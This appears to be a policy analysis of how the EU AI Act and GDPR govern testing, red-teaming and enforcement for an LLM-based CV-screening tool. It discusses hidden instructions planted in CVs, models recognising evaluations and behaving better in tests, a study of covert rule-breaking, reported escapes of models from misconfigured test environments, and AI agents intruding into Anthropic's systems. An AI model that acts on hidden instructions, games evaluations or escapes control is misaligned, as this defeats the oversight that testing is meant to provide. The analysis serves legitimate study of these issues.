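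The ruling gives some support to a vendor investigating why its tool misread certain CVs, since applicants can expect the employer to correct such errors. It gives less support for using the same CVs to develop an unrelated product. A vendor that builds a test collection for its own purposes acts as a controller and will probably have to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

That basis requires the real data to be necessary. The vendor can test whether the tool obeys hidden text by putting the instruction into an invented CV, so it will rarely need a real one for this. It has a better argument for using real CVs to test how the tool handles the untidy layouts and unusual careers of actual applicants. Even then, it should use only as many as the test requires.

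Article 4a of the AI Act does not allow the vendor to use sensitive data, such as an applicant's illness or religion, for security red-teaming, because it covers only bias checks. The vendor would need another exception, such as explicit consent, or would have to filter out these details. The privacy notice must also mention the testing, and applicants can object to it if its legal basis is legitimate interests.

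Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats and business traffic, used software to remove identifying information, and published only overall rates. OpenAI's precautions are a useful comparison, although they do not prove that the study complied with the GDPR. A company can treat a data-sharing setting as consent only if the user actively agreed to it, so a switch that was on by default is not enough.

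The study also excluded requests sent to the model by other companies' software and conversations with attached files. A CV-screening tool built on an OpenAI model would produce this kind of traffic, so its vendor cannot rely on the study's results and needs its own tests.

Regression tests work best if the vendor keeps the same cases for years, but the GDPR requires it to delete personal data once they are no longer needed for testing. The vendor can often solve this by inventing a CV that triggers the same error as the real one. It then checks that the old version of the system fails on the invented CV, adds that CV to the permanent collection and deletes the original.

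## Where do the legal duties and technical practice diverge?

Technical testing mostly measures what an AI system can do, while the law governs what an organisation does to people when it uses one. A CV-screening tool can therefore pass every test its vendor runs and still screen applicants unlawfully, or fail a red-teaming exercise without any breach of the law. Some legal duties involve no testing, and some ordinary testing practices go beyond what the AI Act clearly requires for high-risk systems.

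### Why can a good model make a bad hiring tool?

The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system with an intended purpose, such as ranking applicants for shop jobs, but most published evaluations test a general-purpose model by itself. A vendor's ranking tool also contains instructions for the model, a cut-off for the shortlist and software that reads the CVs, and each of these can change who gets an interview.

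Suppose a test of the model alone gives group A an average score of 60 and equally qualified applicants in group B an average of 58. In both groups the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A gap of two points looks harmless, but its effect depends on how selective the employer is:

| Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
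| 20% | 15% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |

All three rows use the same model. Its developer cannot calculate the last column because it does not know which cut-off each employer will choose. The vendor can calculate it, at least for the range of settings it allows.

A model might explain how to make a poison once someone gets around its safeguards. This matters a great deal to the model's provider under Article 55, but it hardly affects job applicants if a hiring tool built on the model returns only a number between 0 and 100. Model tests help the tool's vendor choose a supplier and decide what to look for, but they cannot replace tests of the complete tool.

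### Does the worst possible result matter legally?

Article 9 limits the vendor's risk assessment to the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Red-teamers look for the worst result they can get, however strange the route. Three findings about the same tool could therefore have quite different legal weight:

- An applicant hides an instruction in a CV. This is easy to foresee, because it costs nothing and might win the applicant a job.
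- An expert with a copy of the vendor's source code needs three weeks to reverse the rankings. That is probably not foreseeable misuse, but Article 15(5), on resistance to attacks, may still require some protection.
- A recruiter gets the tool's chat window to write a rude poem about the employer. This is embarrassing, but it hardly threatens anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

A red team can show that a bad result is possible and how bad it is, but the vendor still has to estimate how often it will happen for its risk assessment. Red-teamers may also miss harm that occurs without an attacker, such as low rankings for ordinary CVs with foreign degrees.

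The gap is much smaller for the most capable general-purpose models, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing. But testing a model without its safeguards creates its own risk. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 happened during such tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It is unclear from these incidents how often a model with its safeguards on would do the same, but they show that a provider should assess the risks of a test before running it.

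### Which harms do tests leave out?

Benchmarks usually measure whether an answer is correct or whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Few measure harm to rights, and an average score can hide it. A CV-screening tool that agrees with experienced recruiters on 950 of 1,000 test CVs is 95% accurate. But if 40 of its 50 errors concern the 100 applicants with long gaps for illness, the error rate is 40% for them and about 1% for everyone else. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups, so the vendor cannot always report only the average.

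Breaking the results down by group still leaves open whether a difference is justified, which is a legal question. Other duties concern things that happen outside the tool, where no benchmark can measure them:

- **Information.** Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool to make or help make decisions about them.
- **Complaints.** The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and a city council's FRIA must describe its complaints procedure. A test of the tool cannot show whether anyone answers the complaints.
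- **Human oversight.** The people who oversee the tool need competence, training and authority. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might exploit the Act's wording, cites a warning from the legal scholar Wachter that firms may add a token human to a process to avoid liability. The employer's records can expose this. A recruiter who approves 120 rejections in six minutes has spent three seconds on each.
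- **Effects on people who never reach the tool.** If the application form does not work with a screen reader, some blind people will give up before the tool ranks anyone, and they will be missing from the test data too.

### Can improvised testing produce good evidence?

The Act requires written test procedures and dated reports. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) concludes that it is hard to meet the Act's expectations or pass an audit without repeatable adversarial testing. It describes a file for each system containing the reasons for its risk category, threat models, red-team plans and runs, repairs, monitoring results and an incident plan. This slightly overstates the law, because Article 9 does not name red-teaming and a simple program may not need it, but it is sound practical advice for a tool built on a language model.

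Testers often find new failures when they depart from the test plan. A tester checking for hidden text may notice that two-column CVs get higher scores, and investigate that instead. The vendor should allow this, record the tool's version and every input and output, and then turn the discovery into a fixed test.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so evidence of a failure can be repeatable even if the failure doesn't occur on every attempt. If a failure occurs in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will show no failure about 60% of the time. A developer who tries ten times and closes the report as "could not reproduce" may be dismissing a real fault.

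### What does good practice add to the high-risk rules?

Three common recommendations for testing go beyond what the Act clearly requires of a hiring tool. The Code of Practice covers all three in some form, but only for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Practice | High-risk systems | Most capable models, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting on a schedule | Not clearly required; the provider sets a frequency it can justify | Lighter tests at set points, and a full assessment after material changes |
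| Independent testers | Not required for hiring tools and most other Annex III systems | Required, with exceptions |
| Publishing results | Not required, although the instructions must state accuracy | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes earlier discussions about removing the rule on independent testers. No similar rule applies to a vendor whose tool ranks 100,000 applicants a month, so the developers who built the tool can also be the only people who test it.

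The difference is partly justified, because an outside team costs money and a hiring tool is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But developers tend to test for the problems they had in mind when they designed the product. A sensible minimum would be one independent test of the complete tool before release and another after any change of model.

If vendors published their methods and failure rates, including rates for particular groups, employers could also compare products before buying. The accuracy figure in the instructions is of limited use for this if each vendor chooses its own test CVs.

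### How well do tests predict behaviour in use?

The most relevant evidence for a hiring tool comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found significant racial and gender bias in leading commercial and open models when they added realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove such bias from a language model's hiring decisions.

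The biases favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. A vendor that checked only whether women did worse would have missed the bias against men, whom EU law also protects. The simple tests were misleading because they left out the conditions under which employers use such models.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

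A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, and tested them in 26 evaluations unlike the training material. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

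The models' written reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though how much is unclear. The 13% is also not an estimate for ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to provoke misbehaviour.

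These studies used models that are now more than a year old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so the problem is probably worse with newer models. Testing on material from real use partly remedies this. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations and predicted the direction of changes more accurately than the exact rates.

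### What follows for a law that relies on testing before release?

The Act lets a provider sell a high-risk system once it passes a conformity assessment, which depends largely on tests. A model that recognises tests could distort the result. In an invented example, a CV-screening tool makes a serious error in 0.4% of cases when its model identifies a CV as a test, and in 2% when it does not. If the model identifies 80% of the test CVs, the vendor will measure an error rate of 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.72%, which is within a limit of 1%. In use, where the model rarely identifies a CV as a test, the tool makes about 2,000 serious errors in 100,000 applications, not the 720 expected from the tests.

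A vendor that knows its model behaves better in tests than in use arguably has to treat this as a known risk under Article 9, because it could hardly call its thresholds suitable if it knew that the measurement was wrong. But the Act does not say this expressly. The standards for high-risk systems would be a good place for a rule like the Code's on models that deliberately underperform in tests.

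Testing before release is still useful. It can catch many ordinary faults, such as a program that cannot read two-column CVs, before they harm applicants, who may never get back a job they wrongly lost. A simple program that adds up years of experience cannot recognise a test, but a tool built on a language model might, so a pass should count only as provisional evidence for such a tool. The lack of an express duty in Article 9(8) to test again is therefore a more serious weakness for these tools. Monitoring can also miss problems, so it does not fully make up for an unrealistic test.

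A vendor could reduce the risk with a staged release. It might supply the tool to three employers for two months, have recruiters read every application before they see the ranking, and then compare the results with the tests. The Act allows this but does not require it. The high-risk duties would apply as soon as the vendor supplied the first employer, since the tool would then be on the market.

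### May outsiders test a system without permission?

Independent researchers could find some of what a vendor's own tests miss. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, but it gives researchers no general right to test a high-risk system and no protection if they test one without permission. Their legal position depends mostly on how they test.

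Asking a public chatbot difficult questions from an ordinary account is usually lawful, but the company's terms may prohibit it, and the company can close the account.

To test for discrimination, a researcher could send an employer pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This deceives the employer without hacking anything. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) points out that research often requires some impersonation, which can bring back criminal risks that had receded in the United States. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would avoid charging good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not cover anti-fraud laws. In the EU, fraud is a matter of national law and normally involves seeking a financial gain. A researcher who only measures discrimination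 should therefore have a good defence, but would be wise to get legal advice in each country.

**Getting past a security measure** is the method with the most legal risk. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing a computer system without right by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Good intentions are not a general defence. Some countries are more lenient. Belgium, for example, has protected ethical hackers since 2023 if they meet conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly and doing no more than necessary.

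Researchers who copy applicants' data also become controllers under the GDPR, with their own duties.

Companies can remove much of this uncertainty by giving permission in advance, known as a safe harbour. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, offers a template called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and waive conflicting terms of service. It covers tests for an "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws, so a bias test could qualify. But adoption is voluntary, and the statement does not bind third parties. If the hiring tool runs on another company's model, that company could still object despite the vendor's promise.

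### What did Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about?

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. The two companies agree that the agents got in through other companies' business software, but disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral followed the rules.

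Cathedral says the agents needed less than 12 hours. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. In its draft report, it calls the result a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

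*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic ended the access the same day. Anthropic says Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products, so the 12 hours may not include the failed attempts. It confirms that Cathedral had access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but not to customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing all its activity.

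*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. The dispute is about how far that permission went. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 allow researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. Researchers must avoid reading communications, except by accident, must not keep any data, and need written confirmation before they disclose a flaw to anyone else.

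It is also unclear whether the programme covered the outside software. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded systems run by service providers. The 2026 rules contain no such exclusion and even offer $100 for certain flaws that third parties repair. In any case, Anthropic probably could not give permission on its suppliers' behalf.

Both companies have an interest in their own version of events, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Stamos thought Cathedral had found a significant problem, that many companies have the same difficulty with outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. His view supports Cathedral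 on the importance of the flaw, but it does not settle whether the company kept to the rules.

Under the programme's rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith, in its "sole determination". This protection is weak because the company decides whether to protect someone whose report embarrasses it. The programme also excludes jailbreaks and harmful model output, for which Anthropic has a separate reporting address. Someone who wants to show that a model discriminates therefore cannot rely on this safe harbour.

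If researchers accessed an EU employer's salary records without authorisation, this would probably be a personal data breach under the GDPR, even if they meant well. The employer might not have to notify the supervisory authority if the researchers kept no copies, since a risk to people would then be less likely.

The EU could better protect outside researchers with a statutory safe harbour for good-faith tests of high-risk systems. A company could object that this would give criminals an excuse and let strangers see customers' data without their consent. Those are good reasons for strict conditions, such as using invented data where possible and reporting quickly, but an independent body, not the company, should decide whether the researcher met them.

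### Does open-ended wording help or harm?

Many gaps between law and practice exist because the Act uses words such as "acceptable", "appropriate" and "state of the art" without setting a number or method. Supporters of this approach argue that technical standards can supply the details and change with the technology. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed list of tests from that year would probably have left out instructions hidden in CVs, but the general wording of Article 15(5) seems to cover them.

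The argument about flexibility is convincing, but the one about speed is less so. The standards on logging and risk management are still unfinished, while lawmakers proposed, negotiated and adopted the Omnibus in about eight months, though changing dates is easier than agreeing on how to measure fairness.

Critics object to who fills in the details of the legal duties and to how companies will use the freedom left to them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. The draft risk standard only partly confirms this concern, because it leaves providers to set the limit for acceptable risk.

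*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes "avoision" by companies, meaning conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and treats loopholes in a law much as security researchers treat flaws in software. A hiring vendor could produce empty paperwork without acting in bad faith. It could identify bias as a risk, add a sentence to the model's instructions forbidding discrimination, pass a simple test with swapped names and sign the report. Karvonen and Marks' evidence suggests that the bias could return as soon as a real employer used the tool.

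Precise rules would not necessarily prevent this. The same paper cites criticism that companies can game the Act's most exact criterion for general-purpose models, the amount of computation used in training. If the law allowed a gap of two percentage points between men and women, vendors would have a reason to aim for 1.9 and ignore how their tools treat older applicants. An open standard at least lets an authority object to a tool that meets every numerical limit and still treats people unfairly.

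It is probably best to keep the standard for the outcome open and make the rules on evidence much more exact. Nobody can say what error rate will be acceptable for every hiring tool in 2030. But a standard could already require vendors to test the complete tool under realistic conditions, repeat the tests at a stated interval and after each change of model, and keep the results of every run for the authority. A vendor could still write a bad report, but it would have to keep a record of the failures that reveal the report's flaws.

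## How are the duties enforced, and do duties of this kind work?

Requiring vendors to keep evidence achieves little unless an authority asks to see it. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission or any national authority had issued a fine or formally found a breach under the AI Act. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so evidence on whether they will work has to come from GDPR cases, US reports on medical devices and a New York City law on hiring tools.

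### Who checks what?

For most high-risk systems, including the CV-screening tool, a national market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act and a data protection authority enforces the GDPR. Under Article 74, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, financial supervisors normally check the systems that banks use for financial services. For AI in policing, border control and the courts, member states must choose a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

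The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the AI Act for the EU's own institutions. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *IMCO-LIBE AI Act Working Group*, told members of the European Parliament that many early commentators took this as a hint that member states should give the same role to their data protection authorities. Few have done so. Italy's contact point for the Act is its cybersecurity agency, Lithuania's is its communications regulator and Latvia's is its consumer protection centre. An employer in these countries may therefore have to explain the same biased ranking to both a data protection authority and an AI Act authority with different expertise.

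The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Before the 2026 amendment, it could also monitor AI systems built by the model's own provider. Article 75(1) now makes it the only supervisor of those systems. It also extends that role to systems built by companies in the same group and to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

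The AI Office's exclusive role covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. If a model company sells a hiring tool built on its own model to a Spanish employer, the AI Office supervises the company and the Spanish authority supervises the employer. The Spanish authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the tool, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. An employer that receives 2,000 applications a month would receive 8,000 in four months. Central supervision still makes sense for a product sold in all 27 EU countries, because otherwise each country's authority might examine the same model.

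### What can the authorities demand?

National authorities can demand full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data when they need it for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already tried testing and auditing without success.

The EU's general law on product checks also lets authorities buy products under a false identity, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An authority could open an account with the hiring vendor, submit invented CVs and compare the scores. It would not need permission, unlike independent researchers, who take a legal risk if they run such tests without it. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because a model company withholds information, the AI Office can obtain that information and must pass on what is relevant within 30 days.

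The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models go further. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the same access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including to its weights. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot learn the tests and prepare for them. In urgent cases, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

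A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the complete file, except for certain confidential or internal documents. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, highlights its combination of broad access powers and tightly structured defence rights.

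A second set of rules, on the AI Office's proceedings against AI systems, was still a draft in November. It covers access to the file and time limits for imposing fines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, broadly supports both parts in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. It mainly criticizes the draft for giving too little protection to third parties who provide information and for not treating everyone equally on time limits. The first criticism matters in practice because a small vendor may hesitate to report the model company it depends on.

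### How high are the fines?

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act: main duties of providers and deployers, and transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR: DPIAs, security, records and breach notification | €10 million or 2% |
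| GDPR: basic principles, legal basis and people's rights | €20 million or 4% |

Article 99 of the AI Act limits fines to the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A hiring vendor with a turnover of €4 million can therefore be fined at most €120,000 for breaching its main duties under the Act. The GDPR has no lower limit for smaller companies, so the same vendor could in theory be fined €10 million for poor security, although the fine must be proportionate.

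Article 99(4) does not list three of the most important duties after release: the FRIA (Article 27), post-market monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73). A provider with no monitoring system would still breach Article 17, which requires one as part of quality management and which Article 99(4) covers indirectly. But a city council that never carries out a FRIA, or a vendor that has good procedures but reports an incident a month late, may face only whatever penalty national law sets.

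The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, up to the same €15 million or 3%, under Article 75c. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its decisions. The maximum fine for a late incident report may therefore depend on whether the vendor built its tool on its own model or on someone else's, which is hard to justify.

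### How many countries are ready?

The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) counted eight national contact points for the 27 member states in March 2026, and the official list had not grown by about August. Three contact points, those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, still await a final national decision, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

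The Commission's list probably understates progress. According to a Future of Life Institute table updated on 17 June, nine member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, 12 had done so partly or had plans to, and six had appointed none. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) are missing from the Commission's list.

But even when a law names an authority, people may not be able to complain to it. According to the table, a Danish law named the supervisors from August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. It is unclear how to reconcile the two. The number of authorities is no better as a measure of enforcement. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30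 European countries, but Ireland alone designated 15 existing bodies.

There is even less official information on staff. The Commission's list gives only names, and its first review of national authorities' resources is due by 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for hiring tools begin. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that member states were struggling with limited capacity and different national structures.

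The AI Office is small too. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 people in the office's safety unit. More than 30 companies received the office's first information requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), so the unit has little more than one person per company.

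The AI Office therefore depends on others to report problems. It has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and confidential reports from whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

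### What happened to the GDPR cases?

Data protection authorities have fined organisations over deployed AI for years. The outcomes vary, and some headline fines did not last:

| Case | Fine | Relevant duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024: ChatGPT | €15 million | Notification of a data breach, among other grounds | The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 |
| Aena, Spain, 2025: facial recognition at airports | €10 million | DPIA | Aena announced an appeal |
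| Foodinho, Italy, 2021: algorithms that scored delivery riders | €2.6 million | DPIA and security, among others | A Milan court annulled the fine; in 2023 Italy's highest court sent the case back |
| Mercadona, Spain, 2021: facial recognition in supermarkets | €2.5 million | DPIA, among others | Final; the company paid early at a reduced rate |
| Clearview AI, Netherlands, 2024: face search engine | €30.5 million | None of the three; it concerned legal basis and transparency | Final; the company did not object in time |

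The Italian authority found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT without a proper legal basis, informed people poorly, did not check users' ages and did not report a March 2023 breach to the authority. The €15 million fine was later annulled, so it is no longer an example of successful enforcement, though many guides still cite it as a warning to AI companies.

The Aena case is more relevant to continuing risk assessment. The Spanish authority fined the airport operator for introducing facial recognition without a valid DPIA, and did not have to prove that the system had misidentified any passengers. An authority could likewise use Article 9 of the AI Act to act against a hiring vendor's poor risk assessment before anyone proves discrimination. That would be harder, though, because under Article 9 the vendor decides which risks are acceptable.

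The cases were also slow. Three years passed between the ChatGPT breach and the Rome judgment. At that speed, the courts would rule in 2031 on a hiring tool that failed in 2028, and the vendor might have replaced the tool several times by then. Fines also have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the EU. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France had already fined the US company Clearview €20 million each, and the campaign group noyb said in 2025 that Clearview had ignored the EU decisions. An order that stops such a company's European customers from using its product might still work.

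### Do incident reports reveal what went wrong?

Makers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This duty is the closest parallel to Article 73, and several teams have studied the reports on devices that use AI.

*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, of safety events involving medical devices that use machine learning. Problems with the input data contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. For a hiring tool, this supports monitoring the software that reads the CVs and how recruiters use the ranking, as well as the model.

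Of the 266 reports, about 43 (16%) described actual harm, and another 70% described hazards or near misses. Most of the reports would not have reached the authority under a rule like Article 73, which leaves out near misses.

Reports can also contain too little information. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the safety issue in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The AI Act could reduce this problem because it requires logs and an investigation after each report. The hiring tool's log, for example, would at least show which version produced a score.

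The system seems to be of some use, since companies and the FDA find faults after release and act on them, often quickly. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation.

None of these studies can show how many failures went unreported. That number is probably much higher in hiring, because a doctor may notice when a scan doesn't match a patient's symptoms, but an applicant sees only a rejection. The FDA evidence is therefore a fairly good guide to the quality of reports about hiring systems, but a poor guide to their number, which it probably overestimates.

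### Did New York's bias audits work?

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools very similar to the one in the example. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with selection rates by sex and ethnic group, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

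For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, New York City's Local Law 144. It applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

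The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) gives stronger evidence of poor enforcement. The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, staff sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

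Some of New York's problems should be smaller in the EU. A tool that ranks applicants by profiling them is always high-risk under the AI Act, however little the recruiter relies on it, so employers mostly can't avoid the duties by saying the tool plays a minor role. The duties also start with the vendor, and an authority can check one vendor more easily than its 50 customers. The fines are also much higher than in New York.

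Both laws also rely heavily on complaints from people who rarely know that a tool has treated them unfairly, and the Danish example suggests that some Europeans may not know where to complain either. The EU is weaker in one respect, because it does not require hiring vendors to get an independent audit or publish their selection rates. Students could not repeat the New York study in Europe, because there would be no reports to look for.

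Neither New York study measured whether the law made hiring fairer. The studies show that writing a duty into law does not by itself lead to compliance, but they do not show what would happen if a well-staffed authority enforced it.

### What will compliance cost?

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission. They listed the tasks that the draft Act required, estimated the working hours and multiplied them by labour costs. They estimated that a company that did none of this work already would spend about €29,000 a year on a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. A new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Commission's own impact assessment gave a much lower figure for the technical requirements, €6,000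 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for the conformity assessment.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, used the same data to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years and almost 20% less investment in AI. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. The total is probably far too high, because Mueller applied the 17% to all AI spending, whereas the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, and because many companies test and document their products anyway.

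These figures date from 2021, before lawmakers settled the final text, and none is based on what companies have actually spent, but they are good enough for a rough comparison. If the vendor pays the higher running costs of about €100,000 a year and its 50 customers process 1.2 million applications, compliance costs about eight cents per application. A start-up with only one such customer would pay more than €4 per application. The duties are therefore cheap for a successful vendor but could keep a small one out of the market, which is a good argument for the simplified quality management that the Omnibus introduced.

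Critics on the other side say the duties demand too little. Three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued in an open letter in November 2026 that the most demanding rules for general-purpose models rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

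The same criticism applies to the hiring vendor, which largely checks itself. New York's experience supports it, since the city found one problem where independent auditors found at least 17. More money for authorities would probably achieve more than stricter duties. A few inspectors who test hiring tools with invented CVs could discover more than another vendor report would, without adding to the costs of vendors whose tools work well.
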